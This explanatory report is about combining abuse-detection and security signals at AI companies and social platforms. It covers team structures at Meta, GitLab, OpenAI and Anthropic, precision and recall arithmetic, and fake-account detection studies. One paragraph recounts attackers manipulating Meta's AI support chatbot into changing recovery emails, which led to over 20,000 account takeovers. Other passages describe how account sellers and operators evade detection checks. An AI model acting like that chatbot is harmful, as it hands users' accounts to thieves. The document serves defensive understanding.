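# Combining abuse detection and infrastructure security in deployed AI services

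## The two teams, their signals and what combining them means

Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic sell access to AI models. Most customers use the models to write, study or program. A small share use them to run scams or write malware, and some of these people get in with other people's accounts or credentials. Two teams usually deal with this. The trust and safety team writes and enforces the rules for using the service. The security team protects the company's systems, accounts, keys and data from intrusion and theft.

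Trust and safety staff tend to start with what a user asked the model and how it answered, while security staff tend to start with logins, devices, network addresses and the timing of requests. Much misuse leaves traces in both kinds of evidence, so a company that combines them might catch more misuse and ban fewer innocent people. Whether it also has to merge the teams is a separate question.

### What each team does

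The usual test for telling the two jobs apart is whether anyone broke a technical control. *Fighting the Forever War*, a draft textbook by Stamos, Grossman and Pfefferkorn for a Stanford course, defines abuse as "the technically correct use of the products we build to cause harm". A hacker who extracts private records from a social network's database has broken a control, which makes it a security problem. Sending a harmful message through the same network is a trust and safety problem, because the network stores and delivers the message correctly and no control is broken.

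The textbook's main example is the Russian propaganda campaign around the 2016 US election. Russian operatives opened fake Facebook accounts, posed as Americans and organised political pressure groups, using the site's ordinary features. Under the textbook's definition, this was trust and safety work. Yet Facebook's chief security officer, Alex Stamos, was the one who briefed the company's audit committee on his team's findings. The definition is adequate for classifying harms, but it can't be used to predict which team will find them.

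The same test applies to AI services, though less neatly. Someone who uses their own paid account to ask a model for a phishing email hasn't broken a control, but someone who steals a company's credentials to access the model has. If someone steals the credentials in order to write the phishing email, both teams have a case to investigate, and each may have only part of the evidence.

Anthropic calls its trust and safety department Safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025), its staff write the usage policy, test models before release, and run classifiers (models that sort text into permitted and forbidden kinds) on live conversations. They also warn or ban accounts and block fraudulent sign-ups. Investigators handle the serious cases. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* describes how they review suspicious activity, identify who is behind it where they can,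 ban the accounts, and use what they learn to improve the classifiers.

Security teams protect a different set of things. OpenAI's job advertisement *Security Engineer, Detection and Response* lists the company's intellectual property, customer data and underlying infrastructure. The staff monitor records from laptops, login systems, cloud services and data centres. A security posting at Anthropic adds model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Security also has its own investigators. At OpenAI, a threat intelligence group sits under the head of security monitoring, according to *Global Detection and Response Lead*.

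Each team has a typical blind spot. A reviewer reading one conversation about scanning a network for weaknesses may be unable to tell a student from a professional tester or a thief, because all three ask the same questions. A security analyst looking at the same account may see a valid password, a valid card and a normal number of requests, and so have no reason to open a case.

Actual departments are less neatly divided than this. OpenAI lists its *Fraud & Risk Analyst*'s team under trust and safety, but the work consists of checking identities and company ownership, investigating coordinated abuse and cooperating with the security team. Anthropic's *Software Engineer, Account Abuse* describes a similar group, which gathers signals at scale, buys data from outside vendors and tries to keep banned users from returning. These job advertisements are evidence that trust and safety staff have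 more than text to go on, though they describe intended duties rather than daily practice. TSPA's *The Purpose and Role of T&S Teams*, a guide from the field's professional association, attributes such differences between companies to the product, the kinds of abuse it attracts, and the company's size and age, among other factors.

### What the company records

A signal is any recorded fact that is evidence for or against abuse. Content signals, such as a request for a copy of a bank's login page, come from what a user asks and what the model answers. Infrastructure signals, such as forty accounts logging in from one laptop, come from network addresses, devices, payments, keys or the timing of requests.

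A large AI company already holds both kinds of signal. OpenAI's *US privacy policy* (2026) lists prompts and uploaded files among the data it collects, along with internet addresses, device identifiers, payment information, approximate location, and the date and time of each request. The policy does not cover content that OpenAI processes for business customers, which separate contracts govern. The obstacle to combining signals is therefore usually who may look at which records and whether anyone has connected them, rather than a failure to collect them.

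Using signals from both content and account behaviour is not new. *How Generative AI Empowers Attackers and Defenders* (Kelley, Rousso-Schindler et al., 2026) lists content classifiers and account classifiers among the common defences against online scams. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* describes automated systems that analyse both what users write and how they behave.

Account provenance is an infrastructure signal that covers how, when and from where someone created an account, and the email, payment method and identity they used. An account opened this morning with a disposable email address and a prepaid card has a different provenance from one that a university has paid for by invoice since last year. A rate pattern, also an infrastructure signal, is how many requests an account or group of accounts sends, and when. If an account sends a request every four seconds, day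 and night, for a week, the requests come from a program rather than a person typing. The program may well be legitimate, which is why Anthropic compares unusual spikes with typical usage before treating them as suspicious.

An API key is a secret string that gives software access to a model and identifies the account to bill. If an engineer at a small firm accidentally publishes its key, a stranger can copy it and run up the firm's bill. Many people can also share one key. A homework app with ten thousand pupils, for example, may send all their questions through a single key, so they look like one very busy customer.

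OpenAI's remedy is the safety identifier, a stable label that the app's maker attaches to each end user's requests. OpenAI's *Safety best practices* recommends it as a way of tracing activity to one person. OpenAI's rules for its cybersecurity models also rely on it when a customer has no zero-data-retention arrangement. If suspicious traffic passes a threshold and the customer has supplied no identifiers, OpenAI may temporarily cut off the whole organisation, so the missing infrastructure signal can lock out everyone behind the same key along with the abuser. If the customer has supplied identifiers, OpenAI may cut off only the user concerned, after human review and warnings.

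### One operator, many accounts

The opposite problem is one person running many accounts. Linkage is evidence that the same person or organisation runs several accounts, such as six subscriptions paid for with one card. An account network is a set of accounts run together, by one operator or for one purpose.

Resellers depend on such networks. A reseller is an unauthorised service that sells access to a model through accounts or keys it controls. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* describes resellers that spread traffic over large numbers of fraudulent accounts to offer Claude to AI laboratories in China, where Anthropic does not sell it. Some buyers want the access for illicit distillation, which is covertly collecting a model's answers at scale to train another model. A reviewer who opens one of these accounts sees only a small part of the traffic, which may look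 ordinary.

In a Sybil attack, one party forges many identities. Douceur named the problem in *The Sybil Attack* (2002) and showed how hard it is to prevent. He distinguished entities, the real parties, from identities, the names they present, and asked how a computer could be sure that two unfamiliar identities on a network belonged to different entities. Without a trusted authority to vouch for them, the only direct proof is a task that two parties can do and one cannot, such as solving two hard puzzles within a time limit.

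That proof is weak, as Douceur showed. An attacker with five times the resources of the weakest honest participant can pass as five participants, because any test the weakest can pass uses at most a fifth of the attacker's resources. If the tests come one after another, even a weak attacker can pass as any number of people by reusing the same resources. Letting accepted members vouch for newcomers does not solve the problem, because an attacker who has enough false members to meet the required number of vouchers can use them to admit the rest.

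An AI company is better placed to verify identities than the strangers in this proof, because it is the central authority over its own accounts and can demand a phone number, a card or a passport. But for most accounts it relies on outsiders, such as banks and phone companies, for that verification. Douceur warned about this kind of reliance. One storage system of his day used internet addresses to help tell machines apart, and a proposed privacy feature for internet addressing would have removed much of the central control over addresses that the system depended on.

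His point about tests that come one after another also applies, at least by analogy, to sign-up pages. New accounts arrive one at a time, so one phone can pass the phone check a hundred times unless the company has linkage, a record of which phones it has already seen.

Stricter identity checks would help, but they burden honest customers and require the company or a contractor to hold their documents. Business Today's *Anthropic may ask for your ID to use Claude* (2026) reported that Anthropic asks for identification in a small number of cases, where activity suggests fraud or abuse, and that an outside firm, Persona Identities, collects and stores the documents. Researchers have not found an easy solution either. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* sorted 90 papers that mention the attack, and about half of them either proposed some form of certification or stated the problem without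 offering a solution.

Links between accounts are probabilistic. A shared payment card is strong evidence of a single operator, while a shared internet address is much weaker evidence because a university or mobile carrier may put thousands of strangers behind one address.

### Three degrees of merging

"Combining" the two teams can mean three different things. In the mildest form, shared signals, both teams use common data but otherwise work separately. A trust and safety reviewer who opens a flagged conversation might see, next to the text, that the account uses the same device as four banned ones. Joint investigation goes further, with both teams working on the same cases. If an API key were stolen, a security analyst would trace how the thief got it, a trust and safety analyst would read what the thief asked the model, and both would write in one file. Under single command, one executive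 runs both teams, as Meta, the owner of Facebook, has arranged.

Each of these ways of combining the teams doesn't necessarily include the others. For example, one executive can run both teams while their databases remain unconnected, and two departments with separate heads can share every relevant record.

This is why two claims need separate tests. The first is that detection improves when it uses both content and infrastructure signals. A company can test this fairly cleanly by running detection with and without the extra signal on accounts whose true status it knows, then comparing the results. Teal's *Safeguards Analyst, Account Abuse*, a copy of an Anthropic job advertisement, describes a very similar task, assessing whether new data sources bring "genuine lift in detection".

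The other claim is that merging the teams leads them to combine their signals. This is far harder to test because it requires comparing different companies, or one company before and after a reorganisation. Companies that reorganise usually change their tools, staffing and rules at about the same time.

There is a reasonable case for the claim about teams. Connecting two databases takes engineering time and legal permission, and somebody with authority has to ask for both. Analysts may also not know what the other team records until they have worked a case together. But the account teams at OpenAI and Anthropic, according to their job descriptions, gather infrastructure signals from within trust and safety. If those descriptions are accurate, many signals can be combined without merging the teams. A study that supports the claim about signals does not support the claim about teams, even when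 both appear in the same argument.

### What a second signal is worth

The claim about signals is less straightforward than it sounds, even though more evidence should be better than less. A worked example with invented numbers shows where the difficulty lies.

Suppose a service has 1,000,000 accounts, of which 1,000 are abusive. A content classifier that flags 90% of the abusive accounts and wrongly flags 1% of the others will flag 900 abusive accounts and 9,990 innocent ones.

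Recall is the share of abusive accounts that the company flags, here 90%. Precision is the share of flagged accounts that are abusive, here 900 out of 10,890, or about 8%, so a reviewer would have to open about twelve files on average to find one abuser.

The cause is the base rate, meaning how rare abuse is. Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000) describes the same problem in software that detects break-ins. It imagines a small computer installation that produces 1,000,000 log records a day and suffers two intrusions, each of which touches about ten records, so only about 20 of the million records belong to an attack. Even if the software catches all of them, it can flag only about 1 in 100,000 harmless records if two-thirds of its alarms are to be real. If it flags 1 in 1,000, about 2% of its alarms are real.

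The detection rate matters much less. If the software in Axelsson's example catches only 70% of the attacks, with false alarms still at 1 in 100,000, the share of alarms that are real drops only from 66% to 58%. He concluded that such systems are limited by how well they suppress false alarms. He assumed his base rates rather than measuring them, but the conclusion holds wherever the things being detected are rare enough. It applies to people as well as to log records. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* starts from the low proportion of hackers among users and proposes waiting-time policies as an alternative to acting on every alarm.

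Suppose the invented service also has an infrastructure signal, which shows whether an account shares a device, card or address with accounts the company has already banned. 80% of abusive accounts and 2% of ordinary ones show this signal. On its own, it is a worse detector than the classifier, with a precision of about 4%. But suppose the company flags only accounts that show both signals, and the two are independent, so that a wrongly flagged account is no more likely than any other ordinary account to share infrastructure with a banned one. Of the accounts the classifier flagged, 720 of the 900 abusive ones and about 200 of the 9,990 ordinary ones remain. Precision rises to about 78%, and recall falls to 72%.

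| Rule for flagging an account | Abusive accounts flagged | Ordinary accounts flagged | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content classifier alone | 900 | 9,990 | 8% | 90% |
| Shared infrastructure alone | 800 | 19,980 | 4% | 80% |
| Both, errors independent | 720 | about 200 | 78% | 72% |
| Both, errors overlapping | 720 | about 2,000 | 26% | 72% |
| Either one, errors independent | 980 | about 29,800 | 3% | 98% |

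"Combining" can also mean flagging an account that shows either signal, as in the last row. This catches nearly every abuser but flags more accounts than reviewers can handle. A claim that combined signals improve detection is therefore incomplete unless it specifies which measure improved and how the other changed.

The fourth row is the most important because it drops the assumption of independence, and real signals will often not be independent. For example, staff at a firm that tests its clients' computer security ask a model about break-in techniques all day, so the classifier flags them. They also share an office network with a colleague the AI company once banned, so the infrastructure signal fires too. Both signals are wrong about these people for the same underlying reason. Past mistakes can also link the signals. If the classifier led to a wrongful ban last month, the infrastructure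 signal now fires for everyone who shares a network address with that user.

Suppose that 20% of the wrongly flagged accounts show the second signal, instead of 2%. Everything else can stay the same, including the signal's 2% rate among ordinary accounts overall. About 2,000 innocent accounts now trigger both signals, and precision falls from 78% to about 26%, which is still about three times the classifier's precision on its own.

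The arithmetic is easier to follow in odds. Before any signal, the odds that an account is abusive are 1 to 999. The classifier's flag multiplies them by 90, which is 90% divided by 1%. An independent second signal multiplies them by a further 40, which is 80% divided by 2%, bringing the odds to about 3.6 to 1 in favour of abuse. With the overlap, the second multiplier is 80% divided by 20%, or only 4, and the odds end at roughly 3 to 1 against. The second signal helps to the extent that its errors differ from the first's, so its accuracy across all accounts can be a very poor guide to how much it adds.

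Overlap among the abusive accounts, by contrast, hardly matters here. Of the 900 that show one signal and the 800 that show the other, between 700 and 800 must show both, so recall stays between 70% and 80%. The number of innocent accounts that show both could be anywhere from 0 to 9,990. Axelsson listed the general form of this worry as an open question in his field: how to be sure that several security measures together do at least as well as each would alone.

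A company can measure whether a given pair of signals is worth combining. If the pair is a classifier's flags and shared infrastructure, the company counts how many of the accounts that the classifier flagged and reviewers later cleared share infrastructure with banned accounts. To do this, the company must link the reviewers' verdicts to the device and payment records for the same accounts.

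## How platforms and AI companies have arranged the two teams

Linking reviewers' verdicts to device and payment records requires someone with authority over both, and companies have put that authority in different places. Facebook (renamed Meta in 2021) has tried several arrangements, which are unusually well documented. Within five years it broke up its central security team, gathered its trust and safety staff into one large department, and then put a single executive in charge of both kinds of work.

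### Facebook disperses its security team

In 2017 Alex Stamos, the Facebook chief security officer who had briefed the audit committee on the Russian campaign, ran a team of about 120 people. That December the company gave his daily duties to other managers, and by March 2018 he had three people left. The others had moved to the product and infrastructure divisions, according to a New York Times report that the security news site Dark Reading summarised.

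The newspaper linked the change to a dispute. Stamos had pressed Facebook to be more open about Russian interference and had wanted his own reorganisation to deal with security and privacy, but he met resistance inside the company. Facebook went ahead with a different restructuring over his objections, which *Facebook's Security Chief Is Leaving to Teach Stanford's 'Hack Lab' Course* (Fleishman, 2018) also reports, citing the Times.

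Stamos disputed parts of the story, writing on Twitter that no executive had ever prevented or discouraged his team from investigating Russian activity. He confirmed that his role had changed. His denial does not address the reported disagreement over how much to tell the public.

In May 2018, Facebook put security in a group with advertising and user growth, under Javier Olivan, who had previously run the growth team (Gray, 2018). When Stamos, the security chief, left in August, the company named no successor. A spokesperson said Facebook had embedded its security engineers, analysts and investigators in product and engineering teams to respond better to new threats (Axios, *Facebook security chief leaves after a bruising year*).

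A reasonable argument for that design is that a security engineer who sits with the people building a login page can point out a flaw before release, while a central department may hear about it afterwards. But embedded staff work for managers whose main job is to get the product out. TSPA's *Approaches to Trust & Safety* describes much the same trade-off for trust and safety staff. Spreading them through the company brings their knowledge into design decisions, but the rules may then differ between products, and staff have an incentive to go along with business leaders who care mostly about growth. A central team has one accountable head and a more independent voice, but other departments may come to see it as an obstacle and stop inviting it to meetings. These are practitioners' judgements, and TSPA gives no measurements to support them.

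Stamos put less weight on how the teams were organised. *Facebook Must 'Pick Sides' When Confronting Moral Issues, Departing Security Chief Says* (Fleishman, 2018) quotes at length a memo to staff in which he blamed Facebook's problems on "tens of thousands of small decisions" that people had made over a decade, under incentives that didn't suit the threats of 2018. He wanted the company to reward staff for holding back a feature when that was wiser. If he was right, moving the security team would have changed fairly little on its own. He also wanted Facebook to collect less information about people and keep it for less time, which would be good for privacy but would leave investigators fewer old records for linking accounts.

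The dispersal continued after he left. ITPro's *Facebook restructures security teams, displacing over 2 dozen employees* describes a later round of restructuring that affected the staff who built intrusion alerts and responded to them. Facebook said it was investing in automated detection and that its security team was still growing overall. Unnamed sources told the New York Times that the company had spent two years dissolving and scattering the group, and that infighting may have contributed.

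### One executive over both teams

By contrast, Meta brought more of its trust and safety work, which it calls integrity, together under Guy Rosen, who had led that work since 2017. Heath reported in *Facebook Splits Up Unit At Center of Contested Election Decisions* that in late 2020 Facebook broke up Civic Integrity, a unit of roughly 300 people that handled elections and politicians' posts, and moved its staff into a bigger organisation under Rosen.

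Then, in June 2022, Meta made Rosen its first chief information security officer, according to Reuters' *Meta names Guy Rosen chief information security officer* (2022). Four years earlier, Facebook had decided that it didn't need a security chief. A memo from Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, made Rosen accountable for both abuse on the platforms and the security of the company's products, infrastructure and information, the news site PYMNTS reported.

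Meta soon enlarged the integrity side. Axios's *Scoop* (2022) revealed that the company was merging the teams that moderated ads and users' posts into a department of roughly 3,000 people under Rosen. Meta said the two teams would learn from each other. Axios's sources said the merger would also save money, and one expected Meta not to replace most people who quit. Both teams were from trust and safety, so the merger doesn't test whether trust and safety should be combined with security. But Axios expected the merged team eventually to use the same tools and systems for ads and posts, and supporters of combining trust and safety with security also hope to get common tools.

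Rosen described the wider arrangement in The Secure Developer's *The Intersection Of Integrity And Security With Guy Rosen*, a podcast interview from about a year after he took over security. The two teams remained separate but both reported to him. They overlapped and worked together closely because, as he put it, "You don't want to ship your org chart to an adversary". An attacker can exploit a weakness that each team thought the other was covering. The arrangement varied among the product groups, but security and integrity staff there usually sat fairly close together. Rosen also recalled that parts of the two teams had been together before his time, had separated for organisational reasons, and had later come back together.

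His clearest example of shared work was account takeover, in which a thief gains control of someone else's account. The integrity team handles the ordinary login process that billions of people use. Its models flag suspicious logins and send those users to an extra check, and the staff measure how many thieves the check stops and how many legitimate users it obstructs. The security team looks for ways around the check, such as a second login screen that was built for another purpose and lacks the same protection. Each job is of limited use without the other, because a well-tuned model can't stop a thief who comes in through an unprotected screen, and repairing the screen does nothing about stolen passwords.

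Account recovery has a similar weakness. Many people signed up years ago with an email address they no longer use, and some providers eventually let a new customer register it. A thief can register the old address, ask Facebook for a password reset and receive the link, because Facebook still treats the address as evidence of ownership. Meta therefore asks users from time to time whether their phone number and email are still correct. In some cases it also asks for a selfie to compare with the profile, but this is little help if the profile doesn't show the owner's face.

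Rosen also placed coordinated inauthentic behaviour in the overlap. This is Meta's term for networks of accounts that mislead people about who is behind them, often to spread political messages. Investigators need to think like security staff, because they are following a capable opponent who adapts. They also need a content policy, because real people may sincerely repeat an operation's messages, and the company has to decide what to do about those people.

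The two jobs differ most in the people they deal with. Security staff usually face someone who means harm. Integrity staff also face spammers and hostile governments, but many of the people who break Meta's rules wrote something in the heat of the moment or didn't know the rule existed. Rosen said these people need an explanation and a way to tell the company it made a mistake. A merged team that treated every rule-breaker as an intruder would handle these people badly.

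Rosen said, however, that any channel for appealing decisions about accounts or spam will, almost by default, fill up with attackers trying to get around the system. Some tell support staff exactly the same story a real victim would. A reviewer who sees only the story has little basis for telling them apart, so login and device records ought to be especially useful here.

Encryption hides WhatsApp messages from Meta, so integrity staff there rely on user reports and on behaviour, such as an unusual volume of messages. These are largely the kinds of signal that people associate with security, and the staff use them because of how the product is built rather than who runs the department.

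Rosen led only part of the integrity work. He said that it needs engineering, policy and operations staff, and that he had mostly concentrated on engineering, alongside counterparts from the other two. Monika Bickert, who oversaw the writing and enforcement of Facebook's content policies, planned her handover with Kevin Martin, the head of Meta's global policy team, according to Reuters' *Meta's longtime content policy chief Bickert leaving to teach at Harvard* (2026). So the people who wrote the rules seem to have had a different boss from the people who built the detection systems.

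Meta dealt with this by having managers from different teams work together closely. For hate speech, an engineering or product manager worked with a policy manager and an operations manager, so that nobody wrote a rule that reviewers and software couldn't apply. If this worked as well as Rosen said, it suggests that teams can cooperate closely without sharing a boss below the chief executive. But Rosen was a senior manager describing his own organisation, and staff further down might have described it differently.

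### Meta after Rosen

It is unclear whether Meta has kept one executive in charge of both teams after Rosen. The integrity work had kept a separate identity within the company. In July 2025 Meta advertised for someone to lead content integrity across posts and advertising, within what it called the "Trust & Safety organization" (*Director of Product Management, Content Integrity Trust & Safety*, 2025). That November Rosen also took charge of AI-driven business operations while remaining head of security, according to a Bloomberg report relayed by Asianet Newsable (2025).

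Rosen told staff in June 2026 that he was leaving, and Calcalist's *Guy Rosen, Meta's CISO and top Israeli executive, announces departure* reported that he would stay for several months to help with the handover. In July Meta hired Assaf Keren, who had run security at PayPal and then at the software company Qualtrics. By 6 December an Israeli news item, mako's *אחרי 13 שנה* (2026), described Rosen's time at Meta in the past tense.

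Meta under Rosen is a documented case of one executive running both security and integrity, but Keren, who now has Rosen's title, may not run both. The National CIO Review's *Meta Appoints New Chief Information Security Officer* describes the role as running the cybersecurity programme and protecting Meta's systems, data and technology infrastructure, which sounds like security alone. SecurityWeek's *Assaf Keren Appointed New CISO of Meta* reports the succession without naming anyone as head of integrity.

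In June 2026, at the end of Rosen's tenure, attackers tricked Meta's AI support chatbot into changing the recovery email addresses on Instagram accounts, then reset the passwords. They took over more than 20,000 accounts before Meta fixed the flaw, as The Next Web's *Meta hires Assaf Keren from Qualtrics and PayPal* (2026) recounts. Rosen had warned of something very close to this in his podcast interview, saying that thieves would try to talk customer support into handing over accounts. The flaw was in the area where he had said the two teams overlapped, and the attack succeeded even though Rosen, whom Meta had put in charge of both, knew the danger. But nobody can tell from one incident whether separately run teams would have done better or worse.

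### Trust and safety inside a security department

GitLab, a service where programmers store and share code, goes further than Meta did by placing its trust and safety team in security operations, within the security department. As of September 2024, GitLab's *Trust & Safety Team* listed four security engineers and one security analyst as members.

Their duties are broader than those titles suggest. They look for malicious activity and remove content that breaks the terms of service, but also handle copyright and trademark complaints and requests to reinstate blocked accounts. A colleague with an urgent case types a security command in the company's chat system and fills in a form, and the answers help determine whether GitLab pages the person on call.

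The arrangement suits some of GitLab's problems well. GitLab forbids using its service to deliver malware or as infrastructure for attacks, but makes an exception for research that meets certain conditions. The same file could be meant for an attack or for teaching, and a reviewer who understands malware is better able to tell which. AI companies face a similar difficulty with requests about breaking into computers.

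GitLab defines an urgent case more narrowly than an AI company would want. Abuse is urgent if it has slowed or interrupted the service, or probably will, or if it could cause GitLab significant legal, financial or reputational damage. Serious harm to a user isn't enough by itself. This may be because the team is part of a security department, or because of the kind of abuse that occurs on a code-hosting site. An AI company that used this rule would rank a request for help in hurting someone by the risk to the company.

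TSPA's guide suggests that GitLab's reporting line is unusual. Most large technology companies have a central trust and safety team, whose head most often reports to the chief executive, the chief operating officer or the chief legal officer. The guide does not list the head of security among the usual choices. In TSPA's view, reporting to the chief executive likely signals that the work is a priority. A team under the chief operating officer may lose out when safety conflicts with revenue, and one under the chief legal officer may concentrate on compliance and have less influence over new products.

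Centralising a team doesn't remove all the gaps, either. TSPA describes central teams divided by job, by product or by type of abuse. If a company divides its staff by type of abuse, a network of accounts used for both spam and fraud could be treated as two unrelated cases, even though both analysts have the same boss. Linking the accounts would fix this, but a reorganisation doesn't do that by itself.

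### Investigators at OpenAI and Anthropic

AI companies publish less about their reporting lines than about their investigations, which have covered account networks, scams and influence operations. Anthropic presents its investigators and Safeguards staff as part of the same effort. Its account abuse engineers are also on the trust and safety side, so an investigator there may be able to get many infrastructure signals from within the department.

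OpenAI's arrangement looks more divided. Its fraud analysts are in trust and safety but work with the security team, while a threat intelligence group is in security itself. That group's name doesn't reliably indicate what it does. Threat intelligence in a security department often means studying people who might break into the company's own network, while in a trust and safety department it is more likely to mean tracing customers who misuse the product. Sometimes these are the same people, as when a hacking group that targets technology companies also pays for a chatbot subscription. Both kinds of analyst would then have reason to look at the account.

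Of the three degrees of merging, these descriptions are decent evidence of shared signals at Anthropic and of some joint investigation at OpenAI. They are much weaker evidence of how often analysts open a case together or how long a request for another team's records takes, because an outsider can't infer either from where a job sits on an organization chart.

### Why these histories can't isolate the effect of structure

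Rosen gave no figures for how much abuse Meta caught before and after he took over security. GitLab's page and the press accounts of how Facebook dispersed its security staff contain no such comparison either.

Meta publishes a quarterly measure, called prevalence, that could in principle show whether joining the teams in 2022 helped. Prevalence is the share of the content people see that breaks Meta's rules, which the company estimates by having reviewers label a sample. Because it covers only what people see, it would miss most of the benefit if joining the teams mainly helped Meta stop account theft. A bigger problem is that much else was changing at the same time, so any fall in prevalence would be hard to attribute to the 2022 change.

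| Change of structure at Meta | What else changed at around that time |
|---|---|
| 2017–2018: security staff move into product and infrastructure teams | Facebook deals with the exposure of the Russian campaign, and Stamos loses his duties and leaves |
| 2022: Rosen takes over security as well as integrity | Meta cuts costs and merges the moderation of ads and posts |
| 2025–2026: Rosen takes on AI operations, then hands security to Keren | Meta cuts roughly 8,000 jobs and reorganises thousands of staff into AI teams, and the head of content policy leaves |

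Changes in the threat are a particular problem because they can make a worse team look better. Suppose a company finds 1,000 hijacked accounts in the year before it merges its two teams and 1,500 in the year after. If thieves hijacked 2,000 accounts in the first year and 4,000 in the second, recall fell from 50% to about 38% even though the team found more accounts. The drop is hard to detect because the company usually has only a rough idea of how many hijacked accounts it missed.

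Companies also tend to reorganise after something has gone wrong. An unusually bad year is often followed by a more ordinary one whatever managers do, so if they merge the teams in between, people will give the merger some of the credit for the improvement. The same problem arises when companies split the teams.

A company could get better evidence by merging the teams in some product groups before others and comparing the groups over the same months. Rosen said the arrangement already varied among Meta's product groups, so Meta had some of the variation this comparison needs. But those groups also differ in other ways, such as that integrity staff can read public posts on Facebook but not messages on WhatsApp. Choosing at random which groups merge their teams first would help, but with only a handful of groups, chance differences could still hide the effect of merging.

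Banks may be a better place to run such a test. They have traditionally split similar work between fraud departments, which watch payments, and cybersecurity departments, which protect networks and logins, though some have combined the two. When a thief logs in with a stolen password and empties an account, the evidence is split between the cybersecurity department, which has the unusual login, and the fraud department, which has the unusual transfer. Banks also have a measure of losses that platforms mostly lack, because customers notice missing money and report it. A bank that combined the departments one branch or product at a time could compare losses in the branches or products that had changed with losses in those that hadn't. If it combined them everywhere at once, in the year after a large theft, it would have no such comparison and would learn about as little as Meta has.

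## Studies of fake-account detection on social platforms

The claim about signals is easier to test than the claim about teams. Researchers working with social networks have published several studies with measurements, mostly of fake and hijacked accounts. These studies give some idea of how many more such accounts a platform can catch when it looks at where accounts came from, when they act and what they are connected to, as well as what they post.

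### Where accounts come from

In 2012, a search for "buy twitter accounts" returned many sellers. Thomas, McCoy and colleagues (2013), in *Trafficking Fraudulent Accounts*, tracked 27 of them and estimated that in active months these sellers registered 10–20% of the accounts Twitter later flagged for spam. With Twitter's permission, the researchers bought 121,027 accounts over ten months, at a median price of four cents. Twitter then gave them the sign-up and login records so they could see how the sellers had made the accounts.

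The sellers were prepared for Twitter's obvious checks. They had registered 79% of the accounts from different internet addresses, and the best-equipped seller had an estimated 22,000 addresses available in a single day. They had confirmed 77% of the accounts by email, mostly with cheap Hotmail addresses. When Twitter required a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to stop automated sign-ups, 92% of their attempts failed, but a program can keep trying. They also stored accounts before selling them, for a median of 31 days and in one seller's case almost a year. Buyers liked older accounts because Twitter needed stronger evidence to disable them.

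Twitter's existing defences mostly looked for abuse in progress, such as spam links or a burst of follows. Unused accounts show no such activity, and Twitter eventually caught only 8% of those that had been purchased. Less careful sellers had more of their accounts caught. The rate was 57% for sellers on Fiverr, a marketplace for small freelance jobs, who often reused addresses, but only 5% for sellers with their own web shops.

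Thomas and colleagues then built a detector from the sign-up records. For each seller, it looks for a pattern in the names and email addresses, such as a first name followed by random letters. It also checks which optional steps the new user skipped, which browser they appeared to have and how quickly they submitted the form. One seller's software completed the form within about a second. The researchers considered using the country, network and hour of registration too, but dropped them because the sellers had spread their sign-ups too widely. Even a seller with thousands of IP addresses used a single program, which left similar patterns across its sign-ups.

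The detector matched 95% of the purchased accounts, but the researchers had derived its patterns from those same accounts, so it probably did less well on unfamiliar ones. Manual checks put its precision above 99.9%. Twitter used it to suspend the accounts that sellers had in stock, and of 14,067 accounts that the researchers ordered immediately afterwards, 90% were suspended by the time they were delivered. Two weeks later, this fell to 54% for a new batch. The sellers had created new accounts that the detector missed, and the researchers had said that they did not expect it to stay accurate once sellers adapted.

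Checks that account sellers can pass may still be worth having because they raise the price of fake accounts. Twitter accounts with a confirmed email address cost $47 per thousand on average, compared with $30 for those without. Sellers asked up to 150 times as much for Facebook and Google accounts with a verified phone number as for Twitter accounts without one.

### When accounts act

Someone who runs thousands of accounts has a limited number of machines and often a deadline for delivering the likes a customer has bought. The accounts therefore tend to act at about the same time and from a small set of IP addresses. *Uncovering Large Groups of Active Malicious Accounts in Online Social Networks* (Cao, Yang and colleagues, 2014) describes SynchroTrap, a system that Facebook and Instagram used to find such groups.

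SynchroTrap reduces every action to an account, a time and an object that the attacker can't cheaply vary. For likes, the object is the page that receives them. For logins, it is the internet address, so this version needs no posts and no list of friends. Suppose four accounts log in from the same address during one week:

| Account | Logins from the shared address |
|---|---|
| A | Mon 9:00, Tue 9:00, Wed 14:00, Thu 20:00 |
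| B | Mon 9:20, Tue 9:40, Wed 14:10, Fri 11:00 |
| C | Tue 10:20, Wed 14:40, Fri 11:30, Sat 8:00 |
| D | Mon 9:30, Wed 22:00, Sun 16:00 |

Two logins match if they come from the same address within a set time of each other, in this example an hour. The system calculates the similarity of two accounts by dividing their matches by their distinct logins, counting each matched pair as one login. A and B have four logins each and match on Monday, Tuesday and Wednesday, so their similarity is 3 / (4 + 4 − 3), or 0.6. B and C also score 0.6. A and C match only on Wednesday and score 1/7, about 0.14. D might be a student on the same campus network. D matches A once and B once, scoring about 0.17 with each, and doesn't match C at all.

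The next step is to link every pair above a threshold, say 0.5, and treat all accounts joined by a chain of links as one group. A and C end up in the same group because both are linked to B, while D stays out. Grouping by chains helps when an operator rotates accounts so that no two of them coincide often. Facebook kept its real thresholds secret, but it found that almost all the accounts in groups of more than 200 were malicious and therefore discarded small groups, which would have included this group of three.

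In August 2013, SynchroTrap found more than two million accounts in 1,156 groups by analyzing five kinds of activity, including logins, page likes and photo uploads. Facebook's security team inspected random samples and judged at least 99% of the accounts malicious for each kind of activity. The login version found 564,000 accounts, of which Facebook's other methods had caught only 12,000 that month. These results show high precision and many new detections, but recall couldn't be measured because nobody knew how many malicious accounts remained.

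Many of these accounts belonged to real people. When Facebook's staff reviewed a sample of the accounts that had promoted rogue apps, they found that attackers had taken over 64% of them through malware or trickery, while 29% were fake. Banning all of them would have punished the victims too, so Facebook gave the accounts a challenge, such as a CAPTCHA, and cancelled only the actions that matched the rest of the group. This milder response did not stop all the abuse. SynchroTrap caught 5–15% of the accounts a second time, some of them after the attacker or the owner had passed the challenge.

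An operator can avoid detection by spreading activity over more addresses or more hours. Cao and colleagues calculated an upper limit on how many accounts could share one address and still escape detection, assuming that no account's active hours may all fall within another's. With four time slots, the limit is six accounts, each active in a different pair of slots. With the 168 hourly slots of a full week, the same formula gives a 50-digit number, so the limit guarantees very little. In practice, the price of extra addresses and the delay to the customer's order constrain the operator.

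Some addresses served more than 100,000 Facebook users a day, so the address became useful only in combination with timing.

### What accounts are connected to

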